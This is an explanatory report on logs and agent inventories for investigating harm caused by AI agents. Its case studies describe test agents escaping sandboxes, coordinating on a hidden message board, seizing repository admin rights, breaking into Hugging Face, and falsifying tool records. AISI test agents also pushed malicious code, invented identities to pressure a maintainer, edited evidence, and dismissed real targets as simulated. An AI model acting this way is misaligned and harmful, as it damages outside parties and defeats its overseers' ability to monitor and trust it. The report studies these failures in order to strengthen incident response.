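# Central logs and inventories of AI agents for incident investigation

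## What investigators need to know after an agent causes harm

An AI agent is an AI model that completes tasks by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research on the web. When an agent deletes a database, leaks a file or breaks into another organisation's computers, somebody has to work out what happened. That may be the company that ran the agent, the model's developer, a regulator or the people harmed.

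Investigators depend on logs and inventories. A log is a record of events in a computer system and when each one happened. An inventory is a maintained list of the agents an organisation runs, with each agent's owner, model, tools, credentials and status. Databases, mail servers and agents each tend to write their own logs, so an organisation that wants to search them together copies them to a central log store outside the agents' control.

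A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. A tool call is a request to use a tool, together with its arguments and result, such as a query to a customer database and the rows that came back. The transcript is the full record of one run, from the instructions through the tool calls to the final output. Where the developer makes it available, the transcript also includes the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

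An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions directly or indirectly cause harm, a definition close to the one in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a narrower category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker hijacks an agent through instructions hidden in a web page, known as prompt injection, and the agent causes harm, that is an agent incident but not a control incident, because the attacker directed the agent. Investigators can rarely tell on the first day which kind of incident they have, because they are still trying to find out whether anyone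 told the agent to do what it did.

### An invented case

A hypothetical company has an AI agent that reads customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The employee who set it up gave it access to the customer database through her own account, which was quicker than asking for a separate one. One night the account exports the full customer list, and the file goes to an outside file-sharing site. A week later a customer complains that strangers have his details. The database log has a single line about the export, with the time and the name of the employee, who says she was asleep.

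### The questions

The company first has to establish whether an agent acted and, if so, which one. The name in the log could refer to the employee, the support agent, another agent she connected and forgot, or an intruder with her password. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, warns that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens (credentials that let software access an account) make it difficult to attribute an action to a particular agent, run and person.

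An agent's own files can obscure who gave an instruction. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed. When OpenClaw's main agent hands part of a job to a subagent, the instruction can appear in the subagent's transcript as a message from the "user". An investigator who opened only that file could conclude that a person had asked for the work.

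To establish what authority the agent had, investigators need to know which account and permissions it used at that moment, and whether any person requested or approved the action. Goli asks for evidence of the permissions in force when the action occurred, because an agent may still have access from its deployment that its current task does not need. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, calls for records that show whether an agent worked with a user's permissions or under a separate identity, and which identity it used for each tool call. In the invented case, the employee's account had permission to export the list, but that does not show whether she wanted anyone to export it.

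What the agent did and what it affected may sound like one question, but the evidence for them sits in different places. The support agent's transcript, if the company kept one, would contain the query, the export and the upload. It might not contain the number of customers in the file, or whether anybody downloaded the file afterwards. For those facts investigators need logs from the database, the network and the outside site. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office to US government agencies, lists what their logs must help establish. The list includes:

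- the identity behind an operation
- the items that someone opened, changed or destroyed
- any change in privileges
- the quantity and types of data that an incident affected

It is usually harder to establish why the agent acted. A ticket may have contained hidden instructions, or the employee may have asked the agent days earlier to send the list to a new supplier, and the agent chose the wrong site. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four classes: the user directly instructed the action, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is insufficient to decide. Ezell and colleagues go further and trace causes to the system, its context and errors in carrying out the task. Both teams value reasoning traces but see limits to them. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of current flagship models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries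 of the reasoning instead of the full text. Ezell and colleagues caution that even a complete trace does not always match the process that produced the action.

Finally, the company needs to know whether other agents did the same. If a hidden instruction in a ticket triggered the export, every agent that reads the same tickets may be vulnerable to it, and so may agents elsewhere that use the same model and harness. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to name the exact model and system version partly so that investigators can group incidents with a common source.

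### What logs and inventories each contribute

| Question | What logs contribute | What an inventory contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The account or credential, and the time | The agents that hold that credential |
| With whose authority? | Requests and approvals before the action; permissions in use | The agent's owner and its approved access |
| What did it do? | The tool calls | Little beyond the tools it had |
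| What did it affect? | Changes and transfers in the affected systems | The systems it could reach, and so where to look |
| Why did it do so? | Instructions, material the agent read, any reasoning trace | The model and tools in use |
| Did others do the same? | Matching actions in other agents' records | The agents with the same model or tools |

The middle rows depend mostly on logs, while the first and last rows need both logs and an inventory. If the company has a perfect log but no inventory, its investigators can find the credential that was used to export the list, and perhaps the name of an unfamiliar process, but nobody can tell them what the process is or who runs it. With an inventory but no log, they might learn that three agents held the employee's credential, but any of the three, or the employee herself, could have sent the file.

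An incomplete inventory also leaves gaps in the logs. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) begins with the question "Does this agent exist, and do we know about it?" It argues that identity checks, permission checks and action records all depend on the agent taking part in them. If someone installs an agent without connecting it to those systems, it never triggers them, and agents outside official control are the most likely to be unconnected.

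OMB's memorandum quantifies the same dependence for hardware and software in general, not specifically for AI agents. At its lowest acceptable level, an agency must list at least 70% of a system's assets in a central inventory and have searchable, retrievable logs for at least 50% of the listed assets. Together, these minimums guarantee logs for 35% of what the agency runs (70% × 50%). At the "advanced" level, where both figures are 90%, the guaranteed coverage is 81%. Even an agency with logs for every listed machine could have none for an unlisted machine that an investigator needs to examine.

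### Why the records must come first

Digital investigators call the advance preparation of evidence "forensic readiness." Livesay (2024), in *NIST releases guidance on boosting cloud-based cyber incident investigation capabilities*, reports that NIST defines it for cloud systems as the ability to gather digital evidence quickly and at little cost because known obstacles have already been dealt with. NIST, NSA and CISA also include asset inventories among the preparations to make before an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that readiness should be part of an agent system's whole life, rather than something its operators attempt after an incident.

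Some of the evidence investigators need is not kept. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. An administrator who restarts the agent two days after an export, hoping to fix it, can therefore erase the log from that night. Transcripts last longer, because OpenClaw renames a transcript instead of deleting it when someone deletes a session. But OpenClaw does not permanently store the full context, meaning all the text the model received before it chose an action, and the files that supplied that text may have changed since.

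Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a record of the original run. Gruber and Hilgert stress that identical inputs may not produce identical traces, because each step depends on the model, its surroundings and the growing context together. If the support agent ran again on the same ticket, it might export nothing, but that would not show that it wasn't responsible for the first export.

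An inventory compiled after the incident has a similar weakness. It lists the agents the company runs now, but somebody may already have switched off the support agent, narrowed its permissions or moved it to a newer model. OpenClaw keeps backup copies of its settings, which Gruber and Hilgert could use to approximate an earlier configuration. Without such copies, investigators have to rely on what people remember.

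If investigators have no records of their own, other parties may still hold some. In the invented case, the file-sharing site may still have the upload, and the model's developer may still have the prompts and outputs. How long they keep these records depends on their own policies. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. A complaint made after one week would fall within the default period, but one made after two months would not. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default, so in those cases the developer would probably have no records to provide.

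Information that one organisation needs from another also arrives late. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026, and by Goli's account OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until July 20. Goli also describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines on June 18 when it met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the government agency concerned, was not notified until September 10, twelve weeks later. These dates are not enough to determine how much of the delay came from missing records, nobody looking or slow disclosure. Whatever the cause, Services Australia could not start its own inquiries until September.

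Without these records, investigators may still learn roughly what happened, but they learn it late and from whatever others chose to keep. The facts most likely to be missing are the agent's instructions, its tool calls and its permissions at the time, which only the deployer (the organisation using the agent) could have recorded.

Agent software does not always keep the records investigators need. *Right to History* (2026) examined several frameworks for building agents and found rules about permissions but no lasting evidence of actions. AIOS had permission groups but no audit log, and LangGraph could pause an agent but produced no verifiable history of the pause. The paper proposes a lasting record that outsiders can check for tampering. OpenClaw's transcripts would help an investigator a good deal but would not meet that high standard.

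Nor have officials settled who should keep what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection as future work, along with the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term that US agencies now use in this guidance.)

### What agents change about ordinary logging

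In a 2023 draft guide, NIST describes log management as a process that runs from generating log data to disposing of it, and lists investigating security incidents among its purposes. Much of this applies to agents, but difficulties arise from the way agents choose their actions.

An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote, so an investigator can often read the code to learn how it would handle a given input, but an agent chooses its steps while it runs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, subagents and outside data as they go, and that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Investigators therefore learn little about which tools the support agent used from a list of the tools it had. Even an accurate log entry for the final upload omits the ticket, the reasoning and the earlier tool calls that led to it.

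Agents also work quickly, and often in parallel. Their records may come from several machines with delays between them and clocks that disagree, which can make the order of events uncertain. If the support agent's clock runs 90 seconds ahead of the database's, an export made 30 seconds after the agent read a ticket will appear to have happened before the agent read it. An investigator who trusted the timestamps would rule out the ticket as the cause.

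An agent's use of a person's account is harder still to investigate, because the log can be both accurate and misleading. The database received valid credentials and recorded the name attached to them. Security staff who watch for odd behaviour may notice nothing, since looking up customers is the employee's job. Gruber and Hilgert describe the central problem as what the agent did "versus what the user requested, knew, or intended", and an ordinary database log has no field for that difference. The log entry for the customer list would be the same whether the employee or the agent sent the command, unless the agent had its own identity or the harness kept a record of that night.

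## How two incidents of July 2026 were reconstructed

In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had to answer these questions about their own agents. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, and agents that AISI was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Both organisations had transcripts of what their agents did, but OpenAI still needed nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was.

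### Three alerts at OpenAI

The agents at OpenAI were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet. They fetched software packages from an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package repository. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces most of the trouble to this service. Agents left each other messages on it, took control of it, and eventually reached the internet through it.

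The first messages came from training runs, before the ExploitGym trouble began. On May 12 an agent that lacked a file left a note in the repository asking any other agent to upload it, and other agents soon began leaving notes too. Around May 26 an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, and also noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what, if anything, it did in response.

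On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other systems. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and they apparently missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the repository the day before.

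The agents carried on for another week, until the volume of their activity made the repository unavailable late on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring raised a second alert on July 5. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and changed settings that pointed to an intruder with administrator control. They took the repository offline and preserved its storage, so the later rebuild did not destroy the evidence. They then revoked the agents' credentials and brought up the rebuilt version.

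This was a sound response to a compromised server, but it did much less about agents that were cooperating to get around their restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at that time or recognize what the communication between agents meant, even though its responders had identified the board when they investigated the June alert.

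Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, read some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's table of events lists no OpenAI alerts from those days.

The monitoring tool raised the third alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, for unusual identity-related requests from accounts connected with the repository. Nothing at first tied them to Hugging Face. Responders matched the alert to ExploitGym and began to stop the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a company store. Some were credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

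### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face had no transcripts, only the traces that the agents had left on its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company caught the intrusion with an AI-assisted system that sorts security signals and flagged the compromise by correlating several of them. Hugging Face could tell from the pattern of activity that an autonomous agent was at work, but it did not know which model the agent ran on.

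The intrusion spread over a weekend, and OpenAI's three alerts also all fell on weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. At that point OpenAI's package repository held messages in which agents had shared Hugging Face credentials, but nobody had yet made the connection.

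In its first analysis, Hugging Face had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models could not be used for this because their safety filters blocked requests full of attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

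Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline on July 27, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The passages explaining where its data came from are in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had taken over a machine that belonged to neither company and used it as a base. While forcing them out of its systems, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that machine. It matched the logged commands with entries in its own platform logs and used open-weight models to decipher most of the encrypted material. This gave it a record of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which it grouped into roughly 6,280 clusters.

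The reconstruction depended heavily on that find. According to noze's daily figures, 3,779 of the actions, more than a fifth, date from July 9, when the agents were still getting out of OpenAI's sandbox and setting up their base. Hugging Face's own logs could have contained few of these. The total is a minimum because it counts only what Hugging Face could recover, and OpenAI describes other outside services through which agents passed requests.

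### The match on July 20

After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's investigators followed a file to an account on an outside storage service that the company calls Organization 1. Agents had entered the account with a credential already exposed on the internet and had stored files there. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

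The matching credentials did not prove a common incident, because agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public web pages, where other intruders could also have found them. OpenAI says only that the overlap made a common incident possible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. These matches were stronger evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to leave either behind.

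OpenAI could have suspected a link sooner, since agents had posted requests on the message board for material from Hugging Face. But the two companies had to share what they had found to confirm it. OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If that was before the July 16 disclosure, a call to OpenAI then might have saved four days.

### A credential that many agents shared

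Until the rebuild of July 5 and 6, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package repository. OpenAI had set it up this way so that agents could download packages.

The company does not discuss how this affected attribution, but many experiments shared the credential, so it had the weakness that Goli warns of in shared accounts. To find the agent behind a log entry, investigators need either a detail that differs between agents, such as a network address, or a transcript that contains the logged request.

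OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads during the rebuild. This closed a security hole, but the company does not report giving each agent its own identity. By July 9, agents had obtained anonymous access tokens from the rebuilt repository. Like the shared credential, these tokens do not help an investigator determine which agent took an action.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem when it studied the incident from outside. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents signed their messages with names they had made up. The investigators at first took one of these names, PHASEONE, for a phase in one of the agents' projects, and learned that it was an agent only on their third visit to OpenAI. To find out who wrote a message, they searched the transcripts for the action that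 had created it, a method that works well as long as the transcript survives.

### Six days with the transcripts

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They agreed with OpenAI to examine only events between June 26 and July 13. They did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, so their findings do not verify OpenAI's account of the alerts.

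The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the main message board, taken from a storage area with about 20 million files and folders. Of these, 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. Agents had cut long files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the 1.2 million entries represented roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

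The other set consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, with full reasoning traces instead of summaries. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words). METR concluded from the two sets that some 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

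METR's findings changed with the search OpenAI used to select transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. This search was reasonable for finding intruders, but it was a poor way to count all the agents that used the message board. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that contained the board's location. METR says it expanded and revised its findings significantly after each return visit.

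#### How much of the record was there

OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the repository in this period. METR has the same understanding but did not check it carefully. Agents also passed files to each other through outside services, but METR believes these services carried only a small part of the relevant communication.

To test the transcripts, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the board's traffic, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. (With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.)

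Part of the missing tenth disappeared when containers, the packaged environments in which the agents ran, reset and wiped the most recent part of a transcript. An unknown share of the transcripts also seem to stop early. A large fraction of the agents ended at about the same time, around the start of July 12, in the middle of the attack, and METR does not know why.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. Each came with only an approximate start and end time, and OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The order of events mattered because the agents were reading and acting on each other's messages. METR devised a way to estimate the times and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. OpenAI's systems therefore held at least some exact times that were not in the transcripts.

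METR also found that agents had falsified tool records in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests as far as it could see. It expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its search missed some cases that it later came across by other means. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is compatible with METR's finding if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received, but neither organisation says whether they did.

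Agents could also, in principle, have altered old messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had regained administrator access to the repository a day earlier. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages during the period it studied, but never saw one succeed. It thinks significant alteration is unlikely.

#### AI analysts

Three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which searched for patterns and picked out passages for people to check. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to a model), which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

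The analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two collections of transcripts, but it had made the differences up. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deception. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, so checking their work became a large task.

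METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the investigation even though it was one of the two models being investigated. METR did not notice it lying about what it had read, but is not confident that it would have caught such a lie. METR argues that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help, which is hard to dispute given the volume of data.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The dates and main stages of the attack are fairly well established, because Hugging Face reconstructed them from other logs and arrived at much the same sequence. The agents' aims are less certain. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR based its view on reasoning traces that its analysts selected and that people could only partly check.

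Running the research model again might have helped with that question, but METR could not do so because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI's investigators did have that option. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, their incident began to come to light on the morning of July 28, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an outside connection alone would not have been suspicious, but one through Tor was.

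The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and had invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs of the same challenge, across seven models, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. They found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which includes the company's own review of the transcripts, reports that nine of the 43 Mythos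 5 runs contained such actions.

Reading every run was worthwhile because some were connected. One agent had left public messages on GitHub, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. Someone who read only a later transcript would not have known where that agent's accounts came from.

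GitHub's public pages were useful but incomplete evidence. When someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Later visitors to the page would have seen only the edited version, but a transcript of the run should contain both the original text and the edit.

The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed. AISI says it detected the traffic after the fact through general monitoring, and that a dedicated real-time monitor for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It draws three lessons: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and tests designed on the assumption that a model may exceed its instructions. These lessons don't include central logging, inventories or fuller records for sensitive commands. AISI is also auditing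 its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which it can do only where it still has the transcripts.

In October AISI (2026) reported that it had improved the security, sandboxing and monitoring of its tests, and examined why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. AISI said in its first account that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The model had frequently concluded in its reasoning traces that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. An investigator with only that evidence might conclude that the attack was an honest mistake.

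Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation and running the model in it. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A simple factual mistake does not explain that result well. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other providers, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

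The targets in the replay really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its reasons were bad. The replay is therefore good evidence of a general tendency and weaker evidence of what drove any one run in July. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat such behaviour as important evidence that a model does not reliably act as intended, whatever it writes about being in a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder; a monitor that accepts the stated reason will tend to let the action pass.

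### Missing records and unused ones

Most of the delay in both incidents occurred because nobody had read, connected or acted on existing records. AISI had the transcripts of its agents' actions from July 25 onwards. OpenAI had an observation from May, a correct diagnosis from the June alert and a message board with Hugging Face's credentials on it. After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs and found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had both been increasing in the training that produced its research model. OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

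Failures to record were fewer, and they did more harm to the reconstruction than to detection. The container resets permanently destroyed history, and log entries made under the shared credential didn't identify individual agents. The missing timestamps look more like a failure to connect, since OpenAI could find exact times for the 20 tool calls that METR used as a check.

The changes OpenAI has announced mostly concern detection and response. Before the incident, it mainly monitored the reasoning traces of agents that wrote code inside the company. It has extended this monitoring to training and test runs of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors examine tool calls as well as reasoning, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If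 responders cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Other changes affect logs more directly. OpenAI is setting a common minimum for monitoring, including of identity and network activity, across its research systems, and is adding sensors to individual machines. It is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to stop a run.

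OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the company is judging with hindsight and now knows what behaviour to look for. In June, responders did receive an alert, understood much of what it meant and let the run continue. The rule about pausing is therefore a more relevant change than the monitoring, because it makes stopping the default. How well the rule holds up will depend on how many false alarms responders get.

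OpenAI is also building a tool that finds and halts test runs by workload, type of agent or task. The tool can stop only the runs it finds, and OpenAI had trouble finding them all after the incident. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models was shut down, but on July 29 they found and shut down one more version of the model, which had been receiving little traffic.

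## Building an inventory of agents and keeping it current

OpenAI might have found the last running version of its research model sooner if it had had a complete inventory. Investigators also have to match agents to the credentials and processes in a log, so an inventory needs to contain more than names.

### What an entry should contain

When Datadog, which sells monitoring software, catalogued its own agents, it found that a list of models was not enough. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney explain that an agent's system prompt (the standing instructions its deployer gives the model) and harness guided its responses, while its tools and connected services determined what it could reach. They recommend recording each agent's owner, exact model, tools and services, and the source of each component. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous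 AI Agents* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also recommends recording who approved the agent, where it runs and which credentials it holds.

An inventory that has to support investigations needs a few more fields.

| Field | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Connects the entry to log lines and past incidents, even if two agents share a name |
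| Accountable owner | Someone who can explain the agent and has the authority to stop it |
| Purpose | A standard for judging whether an action was part of the agent's job |
| Model and harness version | Finds other agents that may have the same fault |
| System prompt version | The standing instructions in force at the time |
| Tools | What the agent could have done, and which tools' logs to request |
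| Credentials | Links an account in a log to the agents that could use it; tells responders what to cancel |
| Data it can reach | The most that the agent could have exposed with its own access |
| Where it runs | The machine or cloud account to preserve |
| Where its logs go | Where to search, and how soon the logs expire |
| Start and end dates | Rules the agent in or out |

Vague entries are of little use. In the invented case, if the support agent's listed purpose is "drafts replies to support tickets", investigators can see that exporting the full customer list is plainly outside it. They would learn almost nothing from "works with customer data". A model field that contains only "Claude" or "GPT" is also too vague. Levine and colleagues point out that each version of a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and that teams tend to keep old models running after they adopt new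 ones. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more models.

The credentials field should hold a name or fingerprint for each credential, never the secret itself. Otherwise anyone who breaks into the inventory, including an agent, could use every credential listed there.

### Why old versions of an entry matter

If a colleague removes the support agent's database access two days after the export, an investigator who sees only the current entry may rule the agent out. The inventory should therefore keep every version of an entry, with the date of each change and the name of whoever made it. It should also keep the entries of retired agents for at least as long as their logs are kept.

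LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from AI applications to the companies that provide models. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download packages. Those versions were available for only a few hours. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code was designed to collect database passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them to an outside address.

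The exact version mattered because installing LiteLLM 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, while the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported the package (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). An organisation could have installed either version without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and other tools sometimes bring it in as a dependency. Levine and colleagues observe that a list of models would not have shown which applications were exposed, since the attackers had compromised neither a model nor a provider.

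LiteLLM's users needed to know which versions they had previously installed to tell whether they were affected. The first check LiteLLM suggests is a command that prints the currently installed version. This would miss an affected version that a user had replaced the next day, so LiteLLM also tells users to check their old builds and deployment logs. It published scripts that search build logs for the two affected versions.

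The period to search was also uncertain. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. An NHS cyber alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, puts PyPI's quarantine of them at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check, but the scripts search only up to 12:44 by default. An organisation that ran them unchanged could have missed an infected build from that afternoon.

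The organisation could have used a dated inventory that included dependencies to list every agent that ran either version on March 24, along with the credentials to replace. It would have to save a new copy of the inventory for every build, because a weekly snapshot would probably miss a package that someone installed in the morning and replaced that afternoon.

### How agents get onto the list

Registering agents before deployment produces the fullest entries, because the person who fills in the form knows what the agent is for, but it misses agents whose owners skip the form. When Microsoft (2025) launched Agent 365, its product for managing agents, the registry covered agents that had an identity in Microsoft's Entra system and those that administrators chose to register. Microsoft said it would add unregistered agents "soon".

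An organisation can instead create an entry whenever it issues an agent a credential. This is harder to avoid, since most useful agents need access to something. But an agent that runs under an employee's account doesn't need its own credential, so it gets no entry. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that a central repository of agent identities is hard to maintain when people install agents on their own computers and run them under their own accounts.

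Scans don't rely on anyone's cooperation. A cloud scan lists the agents in an organisation's accounts with providers such as Amazon and Google, and an endpoint scan looks for agent software on laptops and servers. Each finds only the agents it was built to recognise, in the places it can reach. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced endpoint discovery that at first covered only OpenClaw on Windows computers, with Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent to follow. Its connections to Amazon's and Google's agent platforms were still in preview. Scans also miss agents that start and stop between one scan and the next. For example, a daily scan has a one-in-eight chance of catching an agent that runs for three hours.

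Network monitoring can reveal programs that contact a model provider. Datadog found agents and other applications that bypassed the company gateway and sent requests directly to providers such as OpenAI, so a list based on gateway traffic would have missed them. Monitoring all outgoing traffic catches more, but it won't reveal an agent that uses a model on the same machine or works over an employee's home connection. A request to OpenAI may also come from an ordinary chatbot, so someone has to check whether each match is an agent.

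Expense records are a cruder source. A subscription on a company card may be the only sign of an agent that an employee runs entirely on an outside service. But the card statement arrives weeks later, and free tools never appear on it.

#### Agents that tend to escape

Employees who build agents often don't think of them as something to register. In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 51% of respondents said unexpected agents had emerged in internal automation or scripting, and 47% said they had emerged on platforms for building custom assistants and plugins. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) gives the example of a quick internal script that gains access to several systems and starts making decisions. Employees may not remember when such a script became an agent.

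A supplier can add an agent to purchased software that passed its security review years ago. The agent runs on the supplier's servers, where the customer's endpoint scans can't detect it. Microsoft has arranged for agents from some suppliers, including Zendesk and Egnyte, to appear in its registry without extra work by the customer. For other agents, the customer has to ask the supplier which model the agent uses, what it can access and who keeps its logs. If the supplier won't answer, the customer should record "unknown" in the inventory so that investigators can see what information is missing.

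Subagents can be too numerous and short-lived to list individually in an inventory. An agent might create 50 of them to search 50 folders, and all of them might finish within a minute. It makes more sense to list the parent agent and the kinds of subagent it can create, and to give each subagent its own identifier in the logs, with a link to its parent. A subagent that keeps running or holds its own credentials should have a separate inventory entry.

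### Estimating how many agents are missing

Comparing the lists of agents found by two discovery methods gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

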